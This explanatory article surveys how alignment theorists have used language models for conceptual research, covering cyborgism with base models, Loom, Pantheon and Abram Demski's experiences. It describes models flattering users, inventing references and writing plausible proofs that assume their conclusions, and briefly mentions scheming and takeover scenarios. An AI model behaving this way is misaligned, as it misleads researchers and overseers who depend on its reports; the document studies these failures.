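# Alignment researchers' accounts of using language models in conceptual work

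## What conceptual alignment work is and which models were tried on it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, even when the systems become more capable than their builders. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. Others work on theory, asking what an aligned system would be, how an attempt to build one could fail, and which mathematics describes an agent with goals. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a number of these theorists have tried language models on their problems and written about the results. Some called the output garbage, others reported immense gains, and several have publicly changed their minds.

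Their experience bears on a proposal to align superintelligent AI by handing more and more alignment research to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call this a leading proposal in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, and warn that it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent sabotages anything, because so many of the tasks are hard to supervise. The theorists have been trying models on such tasks for more than three years.

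### Three types of alignment work

Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by the research organisation Forethought in November 2026, divides the field by what the work involves. Empirical alignment research is designing and running experiments, given some notion of what to aim for. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what an aligned AI would be and how to get one, including how to measure progress.

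Suppose a company wants its model to stop flattering users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Training ten versions of the model and scoring each on a flattery test is empirical work. Retraining the product that customers use is direct work. Deciding where tact ends and flattery begins, and whether the test measures the harmful part, is conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt therefore counts the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual, although experimenters usually do it themselves and often find it the hardest part of the job. He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate than experiments because it has no verifiable signal of progress. He also thinks that anyone who automated it well would be approximately done with alignment, because the resulting system could prepare the empirical and direct work.

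The term predates the essay. adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, used it for both "deconfusion", which means making a muddled question clear enough to work on, and the search for solutions. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defines conceptual research more narrowly, as research that neither experiments nor formal methods can help evaluate, so that people can only think and argue about it. He thinks humans have a weak record at such research, and cites long-running disagreements in philosophy and futurism.

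Carlsmith's boundary divides agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and rational choice are, done for the sake of alignment. A proof in agent foundations can be checked like any other mathematical proof. Judging whether its definitions capture anything that matters for AI is a hard-to-check task, meaning one where no test, experiment or proof checker can show whether the result is right. Cotton-Barratt's wider definition includes both kinds of work and suits the accounts better, because the same people do both in the same afternoon.

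### A definition, an argument and a theorem

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says he spends his working days reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He runs no experiments and finds it hard to see how they would be relevant. The closest he comes is searching for papers that already contain his idea, or trying the idea out on other researchers. One commenter objects that without experiments nobody can tell whether the mathematics describes anything real. Another answers that Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity all began as philosophical or mathematical thinking. People who disagree about what counts as progress will also disagree about whether a model has helped.

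"Agent" is one term that needs a sharper definition. A textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, quoted in Willison (2025), defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include worms, thermostats and countries. That definition is too broad for anyone who wants to know which machines might come to resist being switched off, but it is hard to narrow. *A phylogeny of agents* gives the example of an ant colony, which an economist sees as a market, a biologist as an organism and a cognitive scientist as an information processor, each with good evidence. A sharper definition would have to include or exclude the colony and the thermostat for a stated reason, and still work for the next difficult case.

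One argument to test is that capable agents will behave as if they were maximising a single numerical score, or utility. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. She will pay a penny to swap her apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back, which leaves her with the apple she started with and three pence less. Supporters of the argument say that a capable agent would avoid the losses that such inconsistent preferences invite, and that an agent that avoids all of them acts like a utility maximiser. A critic can ask whether she would accept the first trade if she foresaw the third. A critic can also ask what behaviour the conclusion rules out, since even she would count as a maximiser if the score rewarded trading in circles. The commenter who objected to Altair's essay asks him whether he has a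 complete answer to what such "coherence arguments" prove about how agents behave.

Theorems in the field tend to start from a loose hunch. One such hunch is that anything which reliably steers the world towards an outcome must contain a model of the world. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a result from a 2004 paper by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that makes part of this precise. Let X be the state of the environment at the start, A the action taken and Y the state afterwards. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and steering counts as a fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). The mutual information I(X;A) is the number of bits that somebody could learn about the starting state by looking at the action. It is zero for a "blind" policy, one that acts without regard to the state. The theorem is then

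ΔH ≤ ΔH_max-blind + I(X;A)

where ΔH_max-blind is the largest fall that any blind policy can bring about from any starting distribution. Ear plugs are blind, and they quieten a room fairly well. Noise-cancelling headphones do better, and for the extra quiet they must take in information about the sound.

The post works through a small game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five bits and the player submits a string of her own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees none of the bits can reduce the output entropy from 5 bits to about 4.94. She can reduce it to 4.85 if she sees the first bit, to about 4.6 if she sees two, and to zero if she sees all five. Seeing the bits doesn't guarantee a reduction, since a player who sees all five and submits the exact opposite string achieves none.

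The simplest version of the hunch, that any fall in entropy implies mutual information, is false, because some environments settle down by themselves. Much of the work here lies outside the proof, in noticing that problem and finding a statement that is both true and worth proving. The post also says that mutual information is probably necessary but not sufficient for a "world model", which it doesn't define.

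### Five jobs for a model

Researchers have used language models in this work as sounding boards, literature guides, drafters, critics and provers. What counts as good help depends on the role, and so does the evidence that the model helped.

A researcher can use a model as a sounding board by explaining a half-formed idea to it. A good reply exposes a gap or restates the idea in a way the researcher had not considered. The benefit is hard to inspect because it lies in the researcher's understanding. The main danger is sycophancy. Carlsmith imagines asking a model for help with a plan and getting a response that plays to the biases and flaws in the asker's own thinking. To check for this, a user can present the idea as a rival's, or argue the opposite side in a fresh conversation, and see whether the model agrees just as readily. A better but slower test is whether the idea withstands criticism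 a week later from someone who has no reason to be kind.

When a researcher uses a model as a guide to the literature, much of its work is easy to check. The researcher describes a problem, the model names a known theorem or paper, and the researcher looks it up. This exposes most hallucinations, which are confident, plausible statements that the model made up, such as references to papers that don't exist. It takes more careful reading to notice that the model's summary overstates a real paper's theorem, and checking the model's references doesn't reveal relevant papers it left out.

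Drafting means turning notes or a spoken explanation into readable text. A good draft contains the author's claims and no others, and takes her less time to correct than to write from scratch. Only the author can judge whether the claims match hers, by checking whether she believes each sentence. The risk is slop, output that looks convincing but is wrong or empty in ways that are hard to spot. This risk is especially high in conceptual writing because a slightly wrong definition reads as smoothly as the right one.

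More is known about what a good critic does, because one group has tried to measure it. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 1,461 objections to 560 short position texts on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and experts rated them by hand. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the raters scored each objection on seven dimensions, including correctness, strength and centrality. An objection can be correct but address a point that the argument doesn't depend on. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which describes an early release of the data, reports that rating one objection takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than thirty. A user could therefore need most of a working day to properly assess twenty objections that a model listed almost instantly.

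The same benchmarks give a rough idea of how far a model's own sorting can replace the user's. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory. The best models were still well below the ceiling for judging arguments, which Cooper and colleagues estimate from how closely experts agree with one another. However, the index scores models on rating objections, and a researcher who wants a critic mostly needs the model to come up with them.

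Researchers who prove theorems can check their work most conclusively. If the researcher states the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step of the proof, and a mathematician can check an informal proof line by line. These checks can show whether the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions were the right ones. For example, a machine-checked proof of the Touchette–Lloyd inequality would not show that mutual information deserves to be called a model of the world. David Demitri Africa argues that AI can help brainstorm formalisations but cannot yet replace human judgement about whether one captures the right concern.

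### The models

The accounts involve three kinds of language model. Developers train a base model only to continue text, so users steer it by choosing an opening, such as the start of an essay, and picking among the continuations. Developers make an assistant model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training a base model further to answer requests helpfully. That training relies partly on people's ratings of answers, and people's preference for agreement is one source of sycophancy. A reasoning model has also learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first that many researchers could use. The line between assistant and reasoning models has since faded. GPT-5 switched automatically between answering quickly and reasoning, according to 9to5Mac, so an account that mentions only "GPT-5" may not reveal which its author got. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable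 5.2, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI's programming interface rejects requests to switch reasoning off.

| Model | Developer | Public release | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Assistant |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | Assistant |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | Assistant |
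| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview) | Reasoning |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Quick answers or reasoning, chosen automatically |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Assistant with reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | Reasoning |

The last two are the strongest public models of late 2026, and each came out soon after its predecessor. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and introduced Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later,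 on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Within a few months, an accurate account may describe a model that its author no longer uses.

### What counts as a first-hand account

A first-hand account must identify the researcher and the task, but not necessarily the model. Most are posts and comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the websites where much of this research first appears. adamShimi observed in 2021 that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never publish conceptual alignment research, and researchers have reported on their tools in the same place as their results. These reports are not studies, and hardly any researchers count failures or compare work done with a model to similar work done without one. Any figure for uplift, meaning how much faster or better a person works with the model, is therefore the author's own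 estimate and subject to self-report bias.

The 2026 forum thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* contains one of the more useful accounts, because it separates the tasks and gives a sense of how often the models were tried. A colleague of the researcher David Lorell writes that Lorell tries to pass something to a language model at least once a day on average. According to the colleague, the models work best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts that bear on a problem. Occasionally they combine a few such facts to complete a proof that is conceptually simple but technically dense. The colleague calls them almost always useless on anything novel. The comment names Claude Code as a programming tool but doesn't name the models used for theory. Another user asked whether Claude Fable or OpenAI's Sol had made a difference, and was told that tests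 of both were still under way.

In his essay, Carlsmith says he has found frontier models helpful partners in thinking through "various conceptual questions", and he rates them above most smart undergraduates at philosophy. He is a good judge of philosophy, but he doesn't name a model or a particular question, so nobody can try the same thing and see whether they agree.

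## Nicholas Kees and Janus: writing with base models, 2023

Nicholas Kees and Janus's *Cyborgism* appeared on LessWrong in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 was released. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, had spent months with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3, and contributed a long appendix about it. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an alignment company, coined the word "cyborgism". A "cyborg" here is a person and a language model, combined so closely that the model works like an extension of the person's mind, while only the person decides where the thinking goes.

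Kees and Janus were responding to OpenAI's plan to give alignment research to automated assistants under human supervision. They point out that GPT models were bad at most of what an assistant needs to do. The models didn't pursue goals or stay coherent over long documents, had no information about their situation beyond the prompt, and behaved erratically. A developer could train these faults away, but the result would be close to an autonomous agent, and Kees and Janus expect that a powerful agent of that kind would take control from humanity by default. They also expect assistants to become really useful only shortly before they become that dangerous, leaving researchers little time to benefit.

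Their alternative is to leave the model as it is and have a person supply the missing goals and memory. Some of the model's faults then become useful. Because it has no memory beyond its prompt, it can offer a fresh approach to a problem, which is hard for a researcher who has been stuck on it for a month. It also has no fixed character, so it can write in anyone's voice and work from an impossible premise.

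Kees and Janus admit that this position is hard to hold. They compare the problem to improving a missile's aim, where a better shape helps up to a point, after which the engineer has to install a computer that steers. Similarly, anyone who wants a model to be more useful for thinking will be tempted to let it do some of the steering.

### Working in branches

Asked a direct question, a base model may simply produce more questions. Janus instead writes the opening of a document in which the wanted ideas would naturally turn up, such as a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual, and builds the alignment concept into its premise. The work then goes in a loop:

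1. Generate several continuations of the opening. Janus typically makes fewer than five but sometimes more than a hundred.
2. Read them and choose one to continue.
3. Cut it off where it goes wrong, usually within a paragraph, and if necessary add half a sentence or a single word.
4. Generate again from that point, or go back to an earlier branch if this one has gone dead.

Janus wrote a program called Loom that keeps every continuation in a tree, so the user can return to any of them. Janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest single path had about 300.

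The idea for Loom came from the same procedure. In 2020 Janus was using GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and had built a web app that showed up to a dozen continuations at once. In one story a character interrupted a fight scene to explain how "we" prune and weave timelines into a single history through an interface to "Loom Space". Janus branched the story there and prompted another character to ask about Loom Space. One of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", which described its interface and gave principles for its operators. Janus had been saving branches by hand in linked documents and had half imagined a tool like the one in the manual. Janus built the tool after getting direct access to GPT-3.

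Janus hadn't chosen the story's premise or expected a manual, and had mostly kept picking continuations that led towards the puzzle. Such choices can steer a text a long way. Choosing among eight continuations conveys at most three bits of information about what the person wants (2³ = 8), so twenty choices convey up to 60 bits, enough to single out one path from about a billion billion. But the model wrote the text on every path, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the idea in the chosen one was the person's or the model's. Janus also found this control mysterious, and felt that far more came out of the system than went in.

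### Why a base model

Branching is useful only if the branches differ. Janus worked almost exclusively with base models, such as davinci and code-davinci-002, because further training tends to make a model's answers more alike, an effect known as mode collapse. Kees and Janus describe the ChatGPT of early 2023 as playing one limited character that answered in much the same way each time and was reluctant to reason about unlikely hypotheticals. Base models also lack the training that encourages sycophancy.

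Kees and Janus add that high variance is a problem for a company with a mass-market product, because even its worst answers need to be acceptable. It matters less to a researcher hunting for ideas, who can throw the bad ones away and cares about the best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant model's ideas score 60 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a base model's score 40, with a standard deviation of 20. The assistant will usually have the better idea on a single try, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the best of twenty ideas will average about 69 for the assistant and 77 for the base model.

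To gain the extra eight points, the researcher must read all twenty ideas and recognise the best one. That takes much more effort when she is choosing a definition of agency than when she is choosing a title. Judging arguments was slow even for Cooper and colleagues' expert raters, so in conceptual work the effort of judging high-variance ideas may outweigh the benefit.

One commenter thought the authors were too quick to dismiss the extra training as public relations. The commenter argued that if a model writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" when it isn't playing a role that calls for it, something is wrong with its picture of the world, and a researcher should want to fix it.

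### What Janus did and what the authors hoped for

Janus used GPT-3 to explore new framings and concepts, some of which went into published essays. The model was good at naming abstractions and at describing elaborate schemes, in the style of the alignment theorist Paul Christiano, for building an aligned system from human or AI feedback. Janus also used it to draft forum posts from outlines, argue with simulated alignment researchers and generate imaginary comment sections for unpublished drafts. A running joke developed that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, Janus would reply that it had appeared in GPT's output days, weeks or months before.

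The joke is decent evidence that the ideas were varied, but much weaker evidence that they were good, because thousands of pages of speculation will contain many ideas that somebody later has independently. Janus doesn't say how many of the ideas were good or how many bad ones had to be discarded.

This took a lot of time and skill. Janus spent hours a day with the model and describes the output of the first month or two as chaos. Janus learned to control the output through practice and with an interface that made retrying easier.

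In the main text, Kees and Janus say that GPT models are already useful for alignment research. In the appendix, Janus is less positive, writing that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" because it was too weak and the research was difficult. It wasn't capable enough to formalise ideas, for example. Janus had worked with it intensively for only about six months before moving on to other things, and later came to see moving on as largely a mistake.

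According to Janus, the indirect benefits were larger. Janus learned how such systems behave from long exposure to the model, and in 2020 was writing about getting better answers by having a model reason step by step, about two years before the technique became widely known.

Kees and Janus suggest that a model could free a researcher who is stuck by prompting thoughts she wouldn't otherwise have. They list this as an idea to pursue, along with training models on a researcher's own notes and conversations. Their most distant hope is a "neocortex prosthesis", a model so well integrated with its user that it works like an added part of the brain, and that people might share to connect their minds. They call this extremely speculative, and they concede that much of the evidence for the whole approach is anecdotal.

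### The objections

Some commenters doubted that the method could speed research up by much. They appealed to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a machine takes over a fraction p of a job and does its share instantly, the whole job goes faster by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − p)

so handing over half the work can at most double the speed, and handing over 90% can raise it tenfold. One critic would have been very surprised if cyborgism raised the rate of research by even 50%. By the formula, a 50% gain requires the model to take over at least a third of the work. A respondent granted that fully automated systems would eventually outpace human-steered ones, but thought that nobody yet knew how far the human-steered kind could go, and that people should build the tools to find out.

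Kees and Janus had partly anticipated this. They write that speeding up existing work would help only so much, and they hope instead for kinds of thinking that people couldn't do before. Amdahl's law doesn't apply to that hope, but they don't support it with an example from alignment. The closest they offer is the design of Loom.

Another commenter objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. The reply was that this question needed an answer, because keeping the human fully in control was the whole point, but that it also arose for other ways of working with AI. A later commenter was excited about the proposal but thought it false to say without qualification that the human does the steering. That seems right for Loom, where the person makes every choice but chooses from options the model wrote.

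A user called Flipnash had tried something similar and warned that it could be harmful. Flipnash wrote that the boundary between one's own thoughts and the generated text disappears, so a remark by a character can hurt, and that it is easy to lose sleep. Janus had experienced this too, but seeing several continuations side by side had helped, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. Janus recommended the practice only to people who were psychologically healthy and resilient.

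### Trials after GPT-4

Kees later ran a group on cyborgism at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* (2023), one participant, ukc10014, describes using the method to answer an essay in which Christiano asks whether an unaligned AI might still be a good successor to humanity. ukc10014 looked for ideas with the base model code-davinci-002 and developed them with ChatGPT running GPT-4.

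As a branch grew longer, the original notes fell outside the text the model could take into account. The model then began to build on its own output, which became repetitive or turned into rants. Because ukc10014 wanted a consistent answer rather than the detours a novelist may enjoy, they generated many short branches instead.

ukc10014 first had the model write as Christiano, but the results sometimes read like parody. For more variety, ukc10014 set up an imaginary panel on what a "cosmic perspective" would be, as opposed to a human one. Its members included the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, and writers from further afield such as Donna Haraway and Édouard Glissant. The model also cited an apparently non-existent author, "Genersurzenko, V.", and a work by the AI pioneer Frank Rosenblatt that ukc10014 couldn't find. The ideas attached to these citations still seemed reasonable.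 Hallucinated sources may do little harm when the aim is only to collect ideas, if someone removes them before the writing starts.

GPT-4 then broke down a summary of the essay into as many as 100 questions. Many were useful, but none was particularly surprising after what the base model had produced. GPT-4 was better at explaining passages that Christiano had left unclear. The human had to direct the argument, and ukc10014 couldn't say whether the models had reduced the workload, increased confusion, or both.

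The trial is consistent with the claim that base models are better for variety, but can't establish it. ukc10014 tried GPT-4 after seeing the base model's ideas, so GPT-4's questions were less likely to be surprising. The two models also differed in age and strength. A fair test would compare the base and assistant versions of the same model, and ukc10014 suggests trying a base GPT-4 if one were available.

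Kees's next tool moved away from base models. *Pantheon Interface* (2024), by Kees and Sofia Vanhanen, presents a program in which the user types out a train of thought and AI characters interrupt with questions and comments. Kees and Vanhanen had intended base models to play the characters. This worked fairly well until a user's text was added, which looked nothing like the prompts that set up the characters, and then the output always collapsed into "chaotic nonsense". Janus had avoided this problem by adding only small fragments that matched the surrounding style, which is a good part of the skill of using Loom. In the released version, an assistant model, GPT-4o by default, played the characters, and a base model only guessed what the user would write next. Kees and Vanhanen say these guesses are sometimes interesting.

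They found Pantheon especially useful for getting past an empty page and for keeping a train of thought going. This is the project's clearest first-hand report of a model helping someone past a block, though Pantheon ran mainly on an assistant model. The uses they list include brainstorming, journaling and thinking through personal problems, but not alignment theory.

Pantheon also automated the selection of comments. Each default character generated a long list of possible comments and then narrowed it down, favouring surprising ones. One user read the lists and preferred many of the rejected questions to the final choices. The makers replied that they had often felt the same, and had favoured surprise mainly to stop the characters repeating themselves. With Loom, a person would have read the rejected questions and could have kept them.

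### The simulator idea

Janus credits the description of language models as simulators to time spent with GPT-3, recalling in *Simulators* (2022) that the word came without deliberate effort after "hours of GPT gameplay". The essay, which Conjecture also published, distinguishes a simulator from the things it simulates. The laws of physics apply to rocks and to agents with very different goals, but the laws themselves have no goals. Similarly, a base model can produce both dishonest and saintly characters, so a question about the goals of "GPT" may actually be about the character it is producing. The *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which introduces a collection of Janus's writing, counts this among Janus's two most important concepts, along with the picture of a model as a generator of many possible worlds.

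Janus also writes that GPT-3 gave little direct help with writing the essay. The idea came from observing the model closely. This is good evidence that long exposure to language models can teach a theorist about them, but not much evidence that a base model can help with other conceptual questions, such as what an agent is.

In 2023 Janus expected the next generation of models to be significantly more useful for alignment research directly, and planned to work intensively with them again. No later account by Janus or Kees of using base models on alignment theory has come to light, nor has any other conceptual alignment result that its author credits to the method. By November 2025 Janus was at Anima Labs, a nonprofit research institute. In *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), its members describe their work on the psychology of language models, especially whether a model can report accurately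 on its own internal states.

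## Abram Demski: mathematical philosophy with Claude and GPT-4

Abram Demski published *LLMs for Alignment Research* on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2024. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that did much of the early work in agent foundations. Demski mostly talked to assistants, whereas Janus had worked with base models. He mainly used versions of Claude before Claude 3, and he found GPT-4 worse than Claude 2 for his purposes. A model could save him time when he was programming with a language or library he didn't know well, but when he talked to models about his own research, he got "garbage".

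Demski had also tried something close to Janus's method. When a commenter asked whether he had given a base model part of an alignment paper to continue, he answered that he had written the opening of a paper he wanted to read, and that the model's continuation wasn't good enough to be interesting.

### Code and philosophy

The contrast puzzled Demski because programming and mathematical philosophy look alike. Both turn informal ideas into a formal language, and on this view they differ mainly in which language they use. A programmer might turn "list the customers who haven't paid" into code, while a mathematical philosopher might turn "this agent trusts that one" into axioms and definitions.

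Demski asked several people why models were so much better at programming than at alignment theory. Some said that if a model could do alignment theory, everyone would already be dead, meaning that such a model would be dangerously powerful. Demski thinks people would have said the same about programming a few years earlier. He suspects models could become more helpful for safety research without becoming much more capable in other ways.

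Others pointed out that the training data probably contains far less mathematical philosophy than code. Demski says this might be important but isn't sure. He thinks the suggestion that philosophy is simply harder is at most part of the explanation. Given how similar the tasks are, he wants to know what exactly makes philosophy harder.

His description of coding suggests an answer. Claude's code might be junk at first, but he could keep pointing out the problems until it worked. When a program fails, the user can usually see that it has failed, and often where, but a bad definition of trust produces no visible failure. So even if a model's first attempts were equally poor in both fields, the code would improve with each round and the philosophy might not. Demski suggests connecting models to proof-checking programs, which would provide this feedback for derivations but not for definitions.

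The difference could also come from Demski's own skills. He says in a footnote that he may just be a worse programmer than he is a safety researcher, so mediocre help is worth more to him in programming. He had run no systematic experiments, and we can't tell these explanations apart from his impressions alone.

### How the conversations failed

Demski wanted new insights or useful criticism, but by default Claude and GPT-4 enthusiastically agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. When a model praises every idea, its praise doesn't help the user decide which one to pursue, so such sycophancy defeats the purpose of a sounding board even when the user isn't fooled by it.

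When Claude did attempt structured reasoning, it was usually wrong, and Demski describes its reasoning as "based more on vibes than logic". He gives no example from his own mathematics. In the best illustration from *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Claude tried to bring in Constitutional AI as the solution to whatever alignment problem Demski raised. Anthropic trained Claude with this method, in which a model judges and revises answers according to a written list of principles. Claude's arguments for it were sometimes incoherent, though Demski adds that they were no more incoherent than he would expect from a human enthusiast. In another conversation, Claude argued passionately for understanding neural networks "weight by weight" and against more theoretical approaches.

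Demski took this as a sign of intelligence as well as a fault. According to a private source he considered reliable, Anthropic had only wanted Claude to know basic facts about itself. Claude had combined those facts with what it knew about alignment and somehow become an advocate. Perhaps it had learned from human writing that people defend their own profession or country, or only that people who explain an idea at length tend to like it. A commenter suggested more simply that the training method directly teaches a model to love its principles. Demski replied that the enthusiasm was still unintended.

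Demski could discount the advice because he knew the field and who had made Claude. A newcomer might have concluded that alignment researchers generally regard Constitutional AI as the answer.

Invented references were harder to spot. When Demski asked Claude or GPT-4 for papers on a very niche topic, most of the papers they suggested didn't exist, and he often couldn't tell until he searched. He prefers to think of the model as a "prior", a probability distribution over what a person might plausibly say before anyone has supplied the particular facts. An invented reference is quite a good guess by that standard, though many people regard such hallucinations as a malfunction.

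A model can make a good guess at each detail of a reference and still cite a paper that doesn't exist. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 95% chance of getting each of four details right (author, title, journal and year), and that the chances are independent. It will then get the whole reference right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). On a niche topic, where each chance might be 50%, the figure falls to about 6%, although every detail may still look sensible.

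If the problem is missing information, the solution is to supply it, but Demski found the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat programs far too crude for this. He wanted to correct a particular reference and have the model remember the correction later.

How Demski used the models probably explains some of the failures. When a commenter found no prompts in the essay, Demski replied that his were generally many pages of "babble" about a topic. He occasionally pressed enter, skimmed or ignored the response because it was bad, and kept going. The commenter had never had success with long conversations, and instead asked one question, rephrasing it and regenerating the answer several times. A model given pages of loosely organised thought is likely to summarise them. But Demski also made explicit requests, such as turning his ideas into an outline or mathematics, and the results were still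 mostly boring and bad.

### The nervous intern

Demski compares an assistant model to a nervous intern, desperate to prove themselves in their first week, who will run off and write a report at the slightest hint. His brother once told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, but pressed enter before explaining his specific idea. The chatbot produced a reasonable list of things to consider when making any such game, but it would have done better to ask what kind of game he meant.

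Demski thinks several pressures push companies towards this kind of product. Finished pictures are easier to collect as training data than records of artists at work, and a button that delivers a result is easier to imagine than a good interface for working together. The button also appeals to the people who control budgets. His brother's boss was eager for AI that would produce code at the push of a button, while his brother, who worked more directly with the code, used the AI more collaboratively.

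The comparison fits conceptual research because a theorist with a half-formed question can't yet make a request that anyone could fulfil. Demski therefore objected to OpenAI's stated goal of building an automated alignment researcher. He wanted humans to stay closely involved, and he thought a team whose main approach to alignment is using AI to speed up alignment research can easily lose track of what research it is speeding up.

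He proposed pairing engineers, who would build tools, with safety researchers, who would test them in their existing research. In one tool he imagined, a researcher highlights a bad passage and chooses or writes a correction. The system drafts a change to the model's written principles that would prevent similar mistakes and shows how it would affect other answers. The researcher then revises the change until the effects look right. The preview is needed because a small amount of training can have broad, unintended effects, as Claude's strong bias toward Constitutional AI had shown.

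Commenters pointed out that people who plan data centres or build more powerful AI would also want a model that was a good collaborator. If the model multiplied everyone's efforts equally, capabilities work would gain more because more people do it. Demski shared this worry but hoped that training on feedback from safety researchers would direct most of the benefit to safety. However, a model that learned to find gaps in arguments about agents would probably also get better at finding them elsewhere, and within a year Demski had largely stopped relying on the distinction between helping safety research and helping other work.

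### Proofs that look right

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, another theorist, started a forum thread doubting that language models were good for much besides seeming smart. Demski agreed from personal experience and said he no longer felt excited about trying new models. He mainly used Perplexity, an AI search service, for questions where he didn't care much about accuracy. It often made things up even when its references were accurate, though he could at least check the references.

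He wrote that he had been fairly persistent in trying models for research, but that the hallucination rate seemed to go to 100% almost whenever an accurate result would have been useful to him. That rate reflects his questions as much as the models, because an expert rarely needs help with anything easy to find and so tends to ask a model the questions it is worst at. On established mathematics he found the rate low enough for a model to be a great study partner, provided that the student checked other references and didn't ask for novel implications. He had also heard a plausible claim of a tenfold gain in communicating technical ideas from a colleague who used a reusable prompt document. He concluded that such uses were real but overlapped little with his own work.

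Demski described the problem with proofs in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025). By then he found models useful only as sounding boards, and he often didn't read what they wrote. When he asked a model to solve a technical problem, it produced a proof that looked plausible at first glance but assumed its conclusion in one of the steps.

For example, Demski studies when one agent can justifiably trust another, where trusting an agent means not wanting to modify how it makes decisions. Suppose a theorist wants to prove that an agent will trust its successor. A bad proof might go from the claim that the successor reasons as the agent does to the conclusion that the agent would endorse the successor's decisions. If nobody has shown that the agent endorses its own way of reasoning, the proof has assumed the hard part, though that step can look routine in a page of notation.

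Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs could fool Demski for a while. OpenAI's o1 seemed better in the sense that its proofs looked more convincing and he took longer to find the holes. For a user, that can make a model worse. If a correct proof would save S hours, the chance that the model's proof is correct is p, and checking it takes C hours, then asking is worthwhile only when

pS > C

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct proof saves the user ten hours and the model succeeds 5% of the time, so each attempt saves half an hour on average before counting the time spent checking. If she can dismiss a bad proof in five minutes, asking is worthwhile. If it takes two hours, she loses an hour and a half on average. With a new model that succeeded twice as often, she would still lose an hour on average if its errors took just as long to find.

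A colleague predicted that o3-pro's proofs would contain errors so subtle that Demski would need a team of mathematicians to find them. Demski disagreed, because he could ask for a computer-checkable version of a proof and count the attempt as a failure if the model couldn't produce one. This would limit C, at least for work that has reached a formal theorem.

The false proofs don't quite fit Demski's earlier view of hallucination. A model that cites a nonexistent paper may lack the information, but the models that wrote the false proofs discussed established mathematics fluently, so he thought they should be able to recognize a valid step. He would have expected them to write mostly valid steps and fail to reach the conclusion, but they used invalid steps to reach it.

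He returned to the puzzle later in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Tsvi. He guesses that developers have trained models so strongly to do what users ask that the pressure to deliver a proof overwhelms what they know about valid ones. Good research conversation includes moves such as admitting that one doesn't know how to do something, which training does little to reward. He also considers a deeper explanation, that models can do things close to what they have seen in textbooks but are very bad at applying the ideas to new cases.

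If the first explanation is right, different training should help, and at least one small sign suggests that it has. In the blog post *Code* (2026), a physicist asked Claude Opus 4.7 about nilpotent orbits, a topic in advanced algebra. The model answered that it didn't know and could waste the user's time by guessing. The physicist was only moderately impressed by the model's physics overall, but had never seen a language model admit that before.

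### From bad proofs to a bad plan

Demski calls this kind of output slop, and he took up an argument by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that slop could be more dangerous than scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. Wentworth imagines a company that builds the first AI able to speed up research dramatically. The company asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and it produces a plan that looks fine at first glance. Nobody can test the plan on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company's alignment team has only worked on weaker systems and doesn't see what is wrong. The company adopts the plan, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

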